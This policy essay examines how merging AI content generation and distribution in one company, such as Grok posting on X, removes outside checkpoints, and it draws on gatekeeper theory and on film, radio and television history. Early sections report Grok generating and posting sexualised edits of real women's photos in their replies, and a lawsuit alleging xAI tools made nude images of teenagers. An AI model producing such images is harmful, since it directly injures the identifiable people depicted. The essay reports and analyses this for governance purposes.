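# Where governance leverage goes when AI generation and distribution merge in one company

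## What merges, and which checks stood between the steps

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request. In the first years of their wide use, the company that ran the model rarely published the results. A person made a picture with one firm's tool, saved it, and posted it on another firm's site. Several large products now combine generation and distribution. On the social network X, the chatbot Grok makes pictures and posts them, and one company owns both. OpenAI ran the Sora app, which generated videos and chose which ones each user saw. Meta offers AI tools and AI feeds alongside Facebook and Instagram, and Google puts AI-written answers at the top of its search results.

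In a merged product, a single company both generates and distributes content. Generation is producing content with an AI model in response to a request. Distribution is hosting content and deciding who sees it, through a feed, search results or recommendations. When separate companies did these things, each transfer of content between them was a checkpoint, where somebody other than the maker could inspect the content, refuse it or report it. Checkpoints were a large part of governance leverage, meaning the ability of an outside party to change what a company does, whether by law, by refusing it a service or by exposing it. A regulator who could not influence the maker of an image could often influence the site that hosted it.

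### One image through the separated chain

Suppose a woman has posted a photograph of herself, and a stranger wants to alter it so that she appears undressed. When separate companies run the steps, one develops the model and another builds a tool on it. Someone uploads the altered image, a host stores it, and a recommendation system shows it to a viewer. Advertisers pay for all of this.

The developer acts before the image exists. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, says developers can remove harmful material from the training data, filter prompts, block harmful outputs, and hire testers to attack the model and find its weak points. A developer that rents its model to app makers can also write conditions into the contract and cut off an app that breaks them. Developers have both reputational and legal reasons to act. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues,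 2026), a study of the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms as of spring 2025, reports that the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI both require providers to mark AI output. None of these measures help much once anyone can download the model, because the developer can't take it back.

The stranger next needs a tool to make the image. An ordinary image generator refuses the request. It may also attach provenance data to whatever it does make, in the form of signed metadata or hidden watermarks that record that the content came from AI and which tool made it. A "nudify" app is built to fulfil such requests, so the checks on it have to come from the services around it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, describes the old routine in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*. Users had to seek out such an app or follow an advertisement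 to it, leave the social network, make the image, download it and come back to share it. All these services had to be "knitted together", and an outsider could intervene at any point where they connected. Reddit, for instance, bans links to nudify apps as well as the images they make.

Someone then has to upload the content, and they can decide not to. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives them a reason, because it imposes criminal penalties on people who publish non-consensual deepfakes. Site rules also apply to uploaders. Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied, 14 had rules about disclosing AI content, though two of those only encouraged disclosure. The stock image site Pixabay makes uploaders responsible for checking that their AI tool's terms allow them to license the image, so the tool maker's contract still applies on another company's site.

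The host does the most checking in this chain. Nine of the 40 platforms said they look for digital signatures in uploaded files, and five said they run classifiers, programs that guess from the content itself whether AI made it. Meta has said it will label images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock as those companies add metadata to their output. In this case Meta is checking other companies' products and has no particular reason to be lenient. For intimate images, a host can also use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of known abusive images. Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* reports that Ofcom recommended this in May 2026. Hash matching catches repeat uploads, but it would miss the first upload of the stranger's image because that image is new.

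On most social networks, the company that hosts posts also runs the recommendation system, so even in the old chain content didn't pass between firms at this step. The company still decides separately whether to promote what it hosts. Medium, a site for essays, allows AI-written articles but keeps fully AI-generated ones out of its algorithmic promotion because it wants to be known for human storytelling. Yelp bans AI-written reviews but relies more on ranking them lower than on finding and deleting them. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of detecting AI text reliably.

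Advertisers never see most of what they pay for. They can't stop a single image, but they can move their budgets elsewhere if a site becomes known for such images. Hosts use money as well, with six of the 40 platforms limiting what people can earn from AI content. SoundCloud, a music site, said it could approve AI music for distribution or monetization only when the music came from its partner companies. The remaining check is the viewer, who can report the image. In this case the viewer who cares most is the woman herself, and the harm has begun by the time she sees it.

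The seven checks in the separated chain gave outsiders several chances to catch the image, but most of those chances were poor. Thirteen of the 40 platforms in the study had no explicit rules for AI content. The study covers what platforms say, which may differ from what they do, and it cites an audit in which platforms often failed to label AI content that carried standard provenance data.

### The same image through a merged product

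On X, the stranger replies to the woman's post, tagging Grok and making his request. If Grok complies, it generates the altered picture and posts it under her photograph, where she is likely to see it. Pfefferkorn calls this "a one-stop shop". Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told The New York Times (2026) that earlier nudifying tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

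| Handover | Separate companies | Grok replying on X |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to tool | The developer can set terms and cut off an app | Gone: one company is both |
| Tool to uploader | A person must save the image and choose to post it | Gone: asking for the image also publishes it |
| Uploader to host | The host screens other companies' output | Gone as an outside check: the host screens its own output |
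| Host to recommendation system | The host can hold AI content back | Still there, but the company now has its own AI product to promote |
| Recommendation system to advertiser | Advertisers can leave | Still there |
| Recommendation system to viewer | Viewers can report the image | Still there, but the report goes to the maker |

When Grok both makes an image and posts it on X, people disagree about who the uploader is. X's Safety team said that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, Tech Policy Press). On that view, the person who wrote the prompt is still the uploader and X is still a host. According to Truthdig, however, American law holds whoever posts the image liable, and here that is Grok, which can't be prosecuted. If Truthdig is right, the merger has removed a person who could be charged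 as well as a checkpoint.

Hosts have long dealt with bad content by finding it, deleting it and punishing the user. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that this routine addresses the wrong problem when the platform's own model made the image, because the model's ability to make such images on request is what needs fixing. European law has a similar gap. AI Forensics, which audits algorithms, notes that the Digital Services Act governs platforms that host users' content, while the AI Act treats AI systems as products that need safety measures before release and barely addresses their outputs in real time. Grok fits both descriptions. The Digital Services Act does require X, as a very large platform, to assess and report each year on the systemic risks its service creates.

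Merging also makes it easier to trace where a file came from, because a company knows what its own tools made, whereas a host that receives a file from a stranger has to guess. Seventeen of the 40 platforms in the survey had their own AI tools, and nine said they automatically label what those tools produce when users share it. Five of the nine also add watermarks that other sites can read. LinkedIn and TikTok say they run a further safety check when users post, so the inspection once done by a separate host continues there as an internal step. But no outsider performs that check, and the company can end it whenever it wants.

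Gao and colleagues take such measures as a sign that platforms see themselves as co-producers of the content. That seems generous, because Pinterest's terms for its business AI tools make users "solely responsible" for deciding whether the output is fit to publish.

### Checkpoints and chokepoints

A merger removes checkpoints, where a person or software looks at the content, but it doesn't necessarily remove chokepoints. A chokepoint is a service that a company can't easily do without, so putting pressure on the service also puts pressure on the company, without anyone having to look at the content.

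A checkpoint can stop one image and let the next one through while the company carries on as before, whereas pressure at a chokepoint can shut down the whole service. MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-generated pornography, shut down in May 2025 when it lost a critical service provider, shortly after Congress passed the Take It Down Act. A provider in that position can withdraw without reviewing any videos. But withdrawing threatens the lawful parts of a service along with the unlawful ones, so a supplier may hesitate to do it to a large customer. X still needs app stores, although a company that owns more of its own chips and networks has fewer suppliers that could withdraw.

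In legal theory, a gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent misconduct by withholding its help. (The EU's Digital Markets Act uses the word differently, for very large platforms.) A host that screens uploads is a gatekeeper at a checkpoint, and a service provider that drops a website is a gatekeeper at a chokepoint. Overseers turn to gatekeepers when direct enforcement, or holding the wrongdoer itself responsible, is too slow or too hard. In a merged product the host is also the maker, so a regulator who presses X about Grok's pictures is already doing direct enforcement and has no second company to turn to if X refuses.

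### Three routes to a merger

An AI company can merge generation and distribution by buying a platform. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, and in 2023 he founded xAI, which makes Grok. On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X in exchange for shares. According to Fortune (2025), Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt, and said the deal would combine "the data, models, compute, distribution and talent". SpaceX, his rocket company, took over xAI on 2 February 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing. The AI business became SpaceXAI in July 2026, and in October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). Most writing about Grok still uses the name xAI.

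The first of these deals changed less than its date suggests. The news site Semafor described it as an official stamp on "a de facto combination", since the two companies already shared staff and resources, and Grok had been running on X since 2023. SpaceX accounts for both acquisitions as transactions between entities under common control. Before March 2025, X was formally a separate host that could have refused Grok's output, but the same man controlled both companies, so this checkpoint was weak well before the merger removed it. A checkpoint's value comes from separate ownership, which separate company names don't reliably show.

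The prospectus describes X as "a foundational distribution and data engine for the AI ecosystem". In an earlier version of the filing, from May 2026, SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users across Grok and X, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. Roughly four in five did not use those features in a given month, though many of them could still see what Grok posts for others.

A company can also start with a model and build a feed around it. OpenAI had no social network when it released the Sora app on 30 September 2025. Meta had launched Vibes, a feed of short AI videos inside its Meta AI app, the week before. Both recommended new videos based on what a person had already engaged with, according to O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*. So OpenAI decided both what its model would make and how the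 feed would rank it, and the feed favored posts from friends over posts from strangers. OpenAI has since closed the app.

Adding a model to a service that already has an audience is probably the most common route and the least visible. Meta has put a chatbot, writing assistants and photo-expansion tools into its social networks, and Google has added a model to search. YouTube, which Google owns, shows AI-written summaries of videos, and Quora posts AI-generated answers to some of its users' questions. In these last two cases, no user asks for the particular text that appears.

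The route affects who can review the combination. A competition authority can examine a purchase, although merger law is concerned with changes of control, and control hardly changed when xAI and X merged. Adding a new button to an existing app involves no transaction for an authority to review. Structural separation, a rule that forbids one company to own two stages of a chain, would cover all three routes if it applied to products a company builds as well as those it buys.

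### Merging is a matter of degree

Michigan Public's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal'* (2025) reports that Sora videos were flooding TikTok and Instagram Reels within days of the app's release. Inside the app, a video passed only OpenAI's own controls. Once somebody copied it to TikTok, there was again an uploader, and a host that had not made the video and could check it for OpenAI's watermark. But this check may fail. Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok, doubted that even a total ban on AI content would keep it out, because detection keeps getting harder. People who want to hide a video's origin can also get around provenance data.

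Grok's owner also sells access to outside developers, who build Grok into their own software, and there the contract between the model's developer and the toolmaker is still in place. Images can also spread beyond the company's own platform. A group of Tennessee teenagers who sued xAI in March 2026 allege that its tools made nude images of them, which then spread across social media and into chatrooms. "Merged" therefore describes the path of a particular image more accurately than it describes a company. Nobody outside the company has a chance to stop Grok before it posts a picture in a woman's replies, but if someone copies that picture to Reddit, Reddit can still take it down.

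## Why overseers press intermediaries, and what theory predicts when one firm owns them

Pressing one party to stop another's misconduct is much older than the internet. Employers have long had to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and American public companies need an accountant's approval before releasing their annual reports. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman built a general theory of gatekeepers from such cases and asked when the law should make them liable for misconduct that others mainly commit and benefit from.

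His answer was a set of four conditions, which Jonathan Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the internet. Enlisting a gatekeeper makes sense when:

1. the misconduct is serious, and no penalty that an overseer could practicably impose would deter the wrongdoer;
2. the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent the misconduct;
3. the gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could turn;
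4. legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people, who find a gatekeeper harder to deal with when it has to be suspicious of everyone.

### An independent host and an owned one

In the altered photograph case, a stranger asks for the picture and a company's model makes it. A host stands between the woman and both the stranger and the company. The four conditions give different results depending on whether the overseer wants to stop the stranger or the company.

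The stranger is hard to deter whoever owns the host, because he may be anonymous or abroad and probably has no money worth suing for. If the model belongs to a small nudify app, its maker is almost as hard to reach, and an independent host is the obvious party to press. But an overseer can find and fine a large company that owns both the model and the host. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform on which some firms harm users, and concludes that platform liability is unnecessary if the harmful firms have deep pockets and are fully liable for the harm. So there is less need for a gatekeeper when the wrongdoer is a rich company, provided that courts make it pay in full.

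An independent host has some reason to keep abusive pictures out, since it wants users and advertisers to stay. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that such market incentives are not enough. Platforms earn money from engagement, including engagement with what bad actors post, and much of the harm falls on people outside the platform's network, whose losses the platform does not bear. Owning the generator makes this worse, because a host that blocks a picture from its own model not only loses a post but also disappoints one of the model's customers. Laidlaw (2010) points out in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that gatekeepers are useful partly because they usually don't benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A merged company does benefit, so it needs legal pressure more than an independent host does and is less suited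 to be a gatekeeper.

The condition that a gatekeeper "can and will" act requires both power and willingness. An independent host can refuse a picture whatever the generator's owner thinks, but the stranger can post it somewhere else, much as a company whose auditor refuses to sign may look for another auditor. A merged company has more power over the stranger because it can stop the picture from being made. But because it owns the model, it can't restrain the model "regardless of the preferences" of the model's owner.

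A merged company spends less to identify harmful content than a platform that only hosts other people's content. The Laboratorium (2023), the blog of the law professor James Grimmelmann, describes an economic model of such a platform. The platform sees only the probability that an item is harmful, and it can take the item down, leave it up, or pay to find out for certain. A merged company starts with better information because it has the prompt. If the prompt asks for a woman in a photograph to appear undressed, the company has little left to investigate. It should also make fewer mistakes that harm innocent users.

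Kraakman distinguished three gatekeeper roles, which Zittrain also explains. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, as a host does when it reports a nudify app to the police. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test, as Reddit does when it bans links to such apps. A chaperone uses a long, close relationship with a client to monitor and influence the client in more complicated ways, as a developer does when it rents out its model and reviews what its customers do with it.

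After a merger, the company can still turn away users, and it knows its model better than any outside monitor could. But regulators mostly lose the host as a whistleblower. An independent host that found thousands of abusive pictures from one generator could tell a regulator where they came from, at little risk to itself. Once the generator's owner also owns the host, only an employee or an outsider who sees the results is likely to do so.

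### How regulators came to enlist online companies

American courts ruled in 1991 and 1995 on whether two early online services, CompuServe and Prodigy, were liable for what their subscribers posted. Zittrain recounts that the subscribers were hard to find and probably couldn't pay damages, so people soon asked who else might be liable.

Copyright holders had the same trouble with individual users. Before computer networks, large-scale copying took equipment and distribution, so major infringers usually ran a business that the authorities could find. Networks let strangers copy on the same scale by doing one another small favors. Congress responded with the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997, which allowed prosecutors to charge people who shared copyrighted works without seeking a profit. But Congress did not give these prosecutions enough money or priority, and infringement did not fall back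 to its earlier level.

Companies that carry, host or index other people's content were easier to press, though overseers asked less of them than they could have. In Zittrain's account, courts and Congress added duties only where a company already monitored its service for its own purposes, or was able to. For example, Prodigy screened its message boards, and the music-sharing service Napster kept a central directory of file names. A merged AI company fits this pattern well because it already processes every prompt.

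Later file-sharing programs such as Grokster had no central service, so there was no intermediary to enlist. A merger also removes the intermediary, but with nearly the opposite effect. It concentrates distribution in one company that is easy to find, whereas file-sharing software spread it across millions of users who were hard to find and not worth suing.

A government can also regulate users through the design of software, without a gatekeeper of Kraakman's kind. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularized the idea that code is law, which Zittrain credits originally to Joel Reidenberg. A program's design determines what people can do with it, so a government that gets the design changed regulates every user without having to catch any of them. Zittrain expected this to become easier as software changed from a product people took home into a service its maker could adjust remotely. He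 called software makers in that position "Lessig's gatekeepers, rather than Kraakman's".

An online chatbot is that sort of service. Its owner can change what it will draw for every user on the same day and, in a merged product, how the feed treats the result. In a merger, overseers therefore lose a gatekeeper of Kraakman's kind, while one of Lessig's kind becomes more powerful. Zittrain warned that this power would let a short-term panic among regulators become long-term limits, and he argued that ease of regulation should not be the overriding reason to regulate. An order that a model must never edit a picture of a real person would stop the stranger, but it would also stop a satirist, and there would be no second company to object on the satirist's behalf.

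### Large firms made to police others

The accountants and lawyers in Kraakman's theory take their pay from the companies they watch. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists this among the recognized flaws of gatekeepers, along with the worry that they may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. A social network that sells advertising to AI companies has a version of the same problem, even if none of them owns it.

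*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) describes how American agencies found stronger gatekeepers in the largest companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, required Facebook to check the privacy practices of outside firms that handled its users' data. Other agencies gave similar duties to banks, oil companies and drug makers. One reason was staffing, since Facebook had recently hired thousands of compliance reviewers when the whole FTC had about 1,100 employees. The other was bargaining power. Facebook can replace an auditor who refuses to sign, but an app developer that Facebook drops loses access to Facebook's users. Van Loo calls a company with this power an enforcer-firm, and its main sanction is to stop doing business with the offender.

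A merger removes that sanction. An AI company without its own feed depends on another company's, and that company can threaten to drop it. X can't credibly threaten to drop Grok, because the same company owns both.

How much overseers lose by this depends on how well enforcer-firms work, and Van Loo admitted in 2020 that they were untested. He cited a study of public inspectors in which more frequent inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency lowered factories' air pollution by about 3%, but he had no such figure for enforcer-firms, and some of his examples are discouraging. An FTC lawsuit uncovered emails from a health care company that had been sending its telemarketer written reprimands. The company's representative privately reassured the telemarketer that the reprimands were there "so nobody can say that I never told them lol".

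Van Loo also thought that duties to police suppliers might push companies to buy their suppliers or build replacements in-house. An independent supplier keeps secrets from a client because the client may later switch to a competitor or become one. A subsidiary has less to hide from its parent, so on this reasoning a merger can improve monitoring inside the company even though it removes the outside monitor.

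### An invented example with two filters

An example with invented figures helps show how much a second, separate check is worth. Suppose people send a generator 100,000 harmful requests in one year. The generator's filter misses 5% of them, so it makes 5,000 harmful items, and users try to post all of these on a separate host. The host's filter would miss 20% of harmful items if it saw one from each of the 100,000 requests.

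If the two filters err independently, 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of items get past both, which is 1,000 items. The host's filter misses four times the share that the generator's does, but it still removes 4,000 of the 5,000 items that reach it.

Independence is a generous assumption, though. A picture that looks innocent to one classifier will often look innocent to another, particularly if engineers trained both on similar data. Write m1 and m2 for the two miss rates and r for the correlation between the errors, which is zero when the errors are independent and positive when the filters tend to miss the same things. The share that gets past both filters is then

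m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

With the miss rates above, the square root is about 0.087. A correlation of 0.2 therefore adds 0.2 × 0.087, or about 1.7 percentage points, to the original 1%, so about 2,700 items get through, nearly three times as many as before. The host's filter catches 80% of harmful items in general but only about 45% of those it receives, because the generator has already removed the easy cases.

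| Arrangement | Harmful items that get through | Share of the generator's misses that the host catches |
|---|---|---|
| Two filters, independent errors | 1,000 | 80% |
| Two filters, r = 0.2 | about 2,700 | about 45% |
| Two filters, full overlap | 5,000 | 0% |
| Generator's filter only | 5,000 | No separate host |

With full overlap, the host misses everything the generator missed, so the second filter catches nothing more. This happens when the correlation r is about 0.46, the highest it can be with these miss rates. If the host designs its filter to look for what generators tend to miss, r can also fall slightly below zero, and then fewer than 1,000 items get through. The loss from a merger therefore depends on how different the host's filter was. Counting the filters doesn't reveal this, because two companies that buy the same classifier from the same supplier have close to one filter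 between them.

The formula also treats the miss rates as fixed, but each company may be choosing its own in response to the other's. *Multiple Gatekeepers* (Tuch, 2010) makes this criticism of earlier theory about lawyers, bankers and accountants, who often work on the same deal. Each one's ability to deter fraud depends on the others, and splitting the work among them leaves gaps. Van Loo raises a similar concern that overlapping monitors may each assume somebody else is paying attention. Suppose the generator's owner relies on the host and lets its miss rate drift from 5% to 10%, while the host relies on the generator and drifts from 20% to 40%. Even with independent errors, 4,000 items now get through, and most of the second filter's benefit is lost.

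The example also leaves out harmless requests that the filters wrongly block, although The Laboratorium puts that trade-off at the center of content moderation. If each filter blocks 1% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, together they block almost 2%. On 10 million harmless requests, the second filter would wrongly block another 99,000. An overseer may well accept these errors to keep abusive pictures away from their victims, but they are a drawback of having two checks, and a merger can reduce them.

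### The case for a single company

In the same example, a merged company with one filter lets through fewer than 1,000 items if its miss rate is below 1%, which is fewer than two separate companies let through when their errors are independent. If the two companies' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the merged company does better with any miss rate below about 2.7%. It could also run a second filter at the point of posting, as LinkedIn and TikTok say they do.

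A merged company has good reason to expect a lower miss rate. It sees the prompt, the account and the spread of the content, while a separate host usually sees only a finished file and who uploaded it. Suppose a user gets a picture from the model on the 20th wording of a request. A separate host would see one ambiguous picture, but the merged company would also have a record of 19 refusals to the same account a few minutes earlier. It can find every copy of the picture on its own network. It can also retrain or restrict the model so that the same wording stops working for other users, which an outside host can't do by deleting posts.

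The legal argument is at least as strong. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) reviews the reasons for making a firm pay for harm its employees cause. Employees usually can't afford large damages, so they have too little reason to be careful, and their employer has no reason to insist on care if it never has to pay. An outsider may also find it very expensive to work out which of many employees caused the harm. If the firm is liable, the victim doesn't have to identify the employee, and the firm can try to do so itself or change its procedures. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes also has a reason to cut back on the activities that cause it.

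Much of this carries over from employees to business partners. In the separated chain, a victim may face a model developer, an app maker, an uploader and a host, each of which can blame another. Companies may even prefer this arrangement. In *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, Van Loo (2020) thinks the widespread belief that firms can avoid liability under many laws by outsourcing or setting up subsidiaries is only partly right. He argues that courts should treat tools of control, including online platforms, as stronger evidence of liability, and expects society to gain if courts bring harmful activities "back within the fold of the firm". A merger has a similar effect in practice, because the victim then has one defendant that made the picture, published it and can afford to pay.

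Separate hosts may also be less useful to overseers than Kraakman's theory suggests, at least in the United States. *Decorative Safe Harbors*, a commentary on recent rulings from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes courts as narrowing secondary liability, which is liability for helping someone else do wrong. In one of these cases, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court found that social media companies did not aid ISIS through the way they matched content to users. If a host faces little liability for other people's content, a regulator loses little when the host and the generator merge, and may gain a defendant that can no longer say the content is someone else's.

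A merged company can still blame its users, as X did over Grok. What it can't do is blame another company.

### Ability and incentive

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because most of the case for a merger concerns the company's abilities, while most of the case against it concerns its incentives. A merged company can probably reach a miss rate of 1% more easily than an independent host could, but whether it tries depends on how much a miss harms it.

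Suppose, again with invented figures, that cutting the miss rate from 5% to 1% costs the merged company $2 million a year in engineering and in lost business from users who dislike refusals. This prevents 4,000 harmful items a year, at $500 each. A company that considers only money will reduce the miss rate if each missed item costs it, on average, more than $500 in penalties and lost customers. If its only loss is a $10,000 penalty, more than one missed item in 20 has to lead to that penalty. The harm to the woman in the picture may be far greater than $500, but it affects the company's calculation only through the penalty. An independent host calculates differently because, although it also has to pay for its filter, the customers it annoys by blocking the picture are mostly the generator's.

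Kraakman describes an argument by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that a firm may monitor too little, or not at all, if what it finds could help establish its liability. The prompt records that make a merged company so capable would also be evidence against it in court. An independent host has less to fear from finding a picture that another company's system generated. Arlen and Kraakman propose adding a duty to monitor, as in a negligence rule, so that the firm is better off monitoring than not. The yearly systemic-risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act works in roughly this way, since a very large platform breaks the law if it doesn't look for risks.

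One way to test whether ability or incentive matters more would be to upload matched sets of pictures to a merged platform, some from its own model and some from other companies' tools, and compare how many of each it removes or ranks lower. If the platform were more lenient toward its own pictures, that would support the gatekeeper theory. Equal or stricter treatment would count against it, though the company might simply find its own pictures easier to recognize.

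Another test would be to send the same harmful requests through merged products and through separate tools and hosts, then count how many pictures reach an audience. If the direct-enforcement argument is right, merged companies facing serious penalties should let fewer through. The comparison would have to cover several companies, because one owner may be careless for reasons unrelated to the merger. A before-and-after study of X would be especially weak, since Elon Musk controlled both companies well before xAI bought X.

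The timing of changes could be more revealing. If a company cuts its harmful output sharply within days of a threat, it probably had the ability all along and lacked the incentive. Who made the threat also matters. If fines and lawsuits against the company are enough, overseers can manage without a separate host. If the company responds only when an app store or another supplier threatens to drop it, overseers still need a third party, and the merger has only changed which one they must press.

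## Evidence from film, radio and television

The US government has tried several times to put an independent company back between the makers of content and its audience. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1948, the big Hollywood studios had to sell their movie theaters. In 1941 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, protected local radio stations' right to turn down network programs. In 1970 it limited television networks' ownership of the shows they aired.

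| | Film | Radio | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one company combined | Making films, distributing them and running the best theaters | Supplying programs and controlling stations' hours by contract | Choosing programs, financing them and selling the reruns |
| Who could refuse content before | The studios' joint censor, and theaters only in part | Stations, at some risk to their contracts | Networks and stations |
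| What the state did | Made five studios sell their theaters and banned sales of films in blocks | Banned contracts that hindered refusal | Kept networks out of reruns and out of other producers' shows |
| Who could refuse content after | Each theater owner | Each station | Networks and stations, as before |
| What followed | The censor lost its power over about 20 years | Stations still depended on network programs | Networks owned few new series until the rule ended, then most of them |

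### The Production Code and the studios' theaters

In 1930, Hollywood's trade association adopted the Production Code, a set of rules about sex, crime, religion and other delicate subjects in films. It began enforcing the code strictly in 1934, when Catholic groups were threatening boycotts and many states and cities ran censorship boards. Joseph Breen's office read scripts, asked for changes, and issued a seal to each finished film that complied.

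The Production Code seal mattered because studio-affiliated theaters could be fined for showing a film without one. According to Doherty (2007), in *Hollywood's Censor*, the 1934 agreement set the fine at $25,000. In 1942, while the Justice Department was suing the studios, the association moved the fine from theaters to distributors. The old clause was strong written evidence that the studios controlled exhibition.

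The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* (1948) reports that in 1945 five studios had interests in 3,137 of the country's 18,076 theaters, or about 17%, but those theaters paid 45% of the film rent collected by all eight defendants in the case. In the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, the five studios had ties to at least 70% of the first-run theaters, which showed new films before anyone else. In 38 of those cities, no first-run theater was independent. An ambitious producer could hardly do without these screens, so the studios held a chokepoint with a small share of the country's theaters.

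In this case, integration made control over content stricter, so checks do not always weaken when maker and distributor combine. The studios had both the ability and the incentive to enforce a standard. They could keep a film off the best screens, and they had boycotts and government censors to fear. They also needed one another's films, since, as the Court noted, none of the five could fill its theaters with its own, and this gave each some interest in a common standard. A merged AI company, by contrast, can generate as much as it likes, and no joint office reviews its output before release as Breen's did.

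Independent theaters were not entirely free to choose their films. Distributors sold films in blocks, often before the films were made, and a theater that wanted one film had to take the others. The Court banned that condition. It did not order the studios to sell their theaters and sent that question back to the trial court. Most of the justices held that a company may make, distribute and show films unless its purpose or market power makes the arrangement unlawful.

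Each studio then agreed to a decree. The 1949 decree in *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, required Paramount to separate all its American theaters from the rest of its business and dispose of interests in at least 774 of them. The studios took about a decade to finish carrying out the decrees.

The government did not bring the Paramount antitrust case to loosen censorship, so any effect the theater sales had on the Production Code was a side effect. The Court wrote that the question was not "what the public will see", because a film that missed the first-run theaters would reach later ones. That reasoning applied to the defendants' own films, but not to films without a Production Code seal.

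### What brought the Code down

In 1953 the director Otto Preminger released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction. TCM's *The Moon Is Blue* recounts that Preminger knew of Breen's objections and decided to make the film a test case. Breen refused to give the film a seal, and United Artists, which owned no theaters, distributed it anyway.

Theater owners at the time saw the connection with the studios' theater sales. In January 1954 Harrison's Reports (1954), one of their trade papers, recalled that before the studios gave up their theaters, a film without a seal could not play in the important ones. Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin (1954) reported that RKO's *The French Line*, also without a seal, took $57,000 in its first six days at one St. Louis theater that same month. RKO risked a $25,000 fine, less than half of those takings, though it would have kept only part of them.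 The Harvard Crimson's *Movies and Morals* counted three films that had made money without a seal by 1957.

After the war but before the sales, small "art houses" began showing foreign films, many of them without the Code's seal. By 1949 about 100 theaters showed only foreign films and another 250 to 300 showed some. Doherty says these films never earned more than a few percent of the national box office, which he attributes to the studios' control of the big chains. The art houses show that a producer could get around the seal, but that doing so was a poor way to make money while the studios had the best screens.

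The courts changed the law on censorship in the same years. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court held that New York could not ban a film as sacrilegious, because free speech covers movies. The ruling applied to governments, not to the studios' private code. But the studios had a code partly because they feared government censors, and after 1952 they had less to fear. In a case over *The Moon Is Blue*, a judge remarked that the Code would be "plainly unconstitutional" if it were law. Local officials took longer to adjust, and police in New Jersey raided a theater showing the film and arrested the manager.

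Television is the other usual explanation. EBSCO's *Hollywood Studio System Is Transformed* argues that it came too late to have started the fall in audiences, which began in 1946, when most of the country had no television signal. Whatever the cause, weekly attendance fell by half, and owners of half-empty theaters had good reason to book controversial films.

*The Decline of the Code*, a book chapter, lists all these causes along with more liberal public attitudes, and their effects can't be cleanly separated using the available record. The theater sales probably removed the penalty for defying the Code, while the courts and the shrinking audience weakened the reasons for obeying it. The Code survived until 1968, 16 years after the last decree, so studios did not abandon it as soon as they could. The sales also left much of the industry unchanged. Macmillan's *The Paramount Decision*, from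 a film textbook, says the studios kept control of distribution, while art houses and drive-ins gained room in exhibition.

A federal judge ended the decrees in August 2020. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc*, Torres (2020) accepted the government's argument that the old cartel was gone and unlikely to return, but kept the bans on block sales and on deals with whole theater chains for two more years. Her order also shows that a separation limited to named companies leaves others free to combine the same two stages. The decrees bound only the original defendants, so they never covered Disney, the leading distributor by 2018, or Netflix, which makes films and shows them on its own service.

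### The right of stations to refuse

Radio networks of the 1930s owned some stations and controlled many others by contract. By the end of 1938, 341 of the 660 commercial stations in the United States belonged to a national network, and these stations had more than 97% of the nighttime transmitting power. Contracts let a network claim a station's hours at short notice. A station that rejected an NBC program had to be ready to show that its replacement served the public better.

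The FCC licensed stations but had no direct authority over networks, so its 1941 chain broadcasting rules set conditions on station licenses. The FCC would deny a license to any station whose network contract hindered it from rejecting programs it reasonably thought unsuitable, or from replacing a program with one of greater local or national importance. Other rules limited exclusive contracts and stopped one company from running two networks. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943, and NBC sold its second network, which became ABC.

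A station's right to refuse programs is worth little if it has nothing else to broadcast. Langlois (2018), in *Hunting the Big Five*, argues that the FCC made this problem worse by insisting on small local stations, which couldn't afford good programs of their own and so had to join a network, usually the largest. He thinks a few powerful regional stations would have kept DuMont, a fourth television network, in business.

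Stations did not always use their right to reject network programs well. In the 1950s and 1960s, WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, kept network coverage of the civil rights movement off the air, and its Black viewers had no other way to get those programs. Although WLBT was formally an independent checkpoint, the public needed protection from it. A federal appeals court threw out the renewal of its license in 1969.

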